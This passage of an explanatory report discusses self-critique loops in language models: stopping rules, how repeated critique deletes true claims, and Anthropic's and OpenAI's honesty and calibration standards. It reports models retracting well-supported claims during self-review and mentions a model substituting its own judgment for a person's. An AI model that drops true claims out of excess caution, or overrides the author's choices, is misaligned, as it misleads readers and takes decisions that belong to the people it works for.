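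False claims on the list could still mislead readers, and in a system like Constitutional AI, the list would repeat the harmful advice that the revision was meant to remove. The list should stay out of the writer's context in later rounds because, if Chang's account of entrainment is right, a writer that sees the removed claims may put some of them back, including false ones.

### Stopping after one round

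Liao and colleagues' self-review experiment gives the best reason to stop early, because the models made most of their retractions after the first round. The GPT models, however, had already made most of theirs by the end of that round, so stopping then would not have prevented them. Nobody checked whether the retracted claims were true.

Shao and colleagues let their model revise its proofs of olympiad-level problems up to seven times, and the average score rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. They had trained the model to assess its own proofs, and it stopped revising as soon as it gave one a perfect score. For the hardest problems, they kept a pool of candidate proofs and chose the 64 with the highest scores for each new round. A bad revision therefore did not necessarily replace the proof it came from, a protection that most loops lack.

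Later rounds of critique are probably worth having when the critic can check its objections, as it can with a proof, and risky when it can only judge how plausible a claim sounds. Stopping after one critique leaves some errors in place. The critic of the 200 claims misses 20% of the false ones, and a second, independent critique would reduce this to 4%. But if every objection led to a deletion, the second critique would also raise the loss of true claims from 20% to 36%.

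Chang found that two reviews of the same text shared only about 60% of their points, so a second review turns up new objections. A developer could collect several reviews of the original draft, check the objections, and rewrite the draft once. This would catch more errors than a single review without exposing the text to repeated rewriting. Chang did not test this procedure; it is a suggestion based on these results.

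### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish standards that would count against dropping well-supported claims during revision. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, but says that Claude may not always live up to it. A separate guide, also called *Claude’s Constitution*, includes calibration and avoiding "epistemic cowardice" (roughly, giving vague answers to avoid controversy) among its standards of honesty. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that the risks of excessive caution are "just as real to us" as those of harm or dishonesty.

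Infinity Compliance's *Anthropic is training Claude to disagree* quotes the constitution's statement that Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". By this standard, expert doubt alone does not justify removing a well-supported claim. But the model must still decide what counts as a good reason, and a critic that underrates the argument for an unconventional claim will conclude that it has no good reason to disagree with the experts.

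OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) named expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors. This guidance favours lowering confidence over deleting claims, but it could also encourage hedges the text doesn't call for.

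*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec warning that a model undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone really wants. The passage isn't about editing, but under the same principle, a model revising a draft would point out a doubtful claim and let the author decide whether to keep it. A list of removed claims would make this possible.

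These standards don't guarantee much about behaviour. OpenAI reports that in its own tests GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, but the tests cover everything from safety to the quality of the work, so these rates don't measure how well the models handle doubtful claims. Both companies ask for honesty about uncertainty, yet GPT-6-astra retracted far more claims than Claude Opus 5.5 in Liao and colleagues' self-review experiment. Because the standards leave so much room for interpretation, a developer who wants a revision step to preserve true claims should say so in the instructions for that step.
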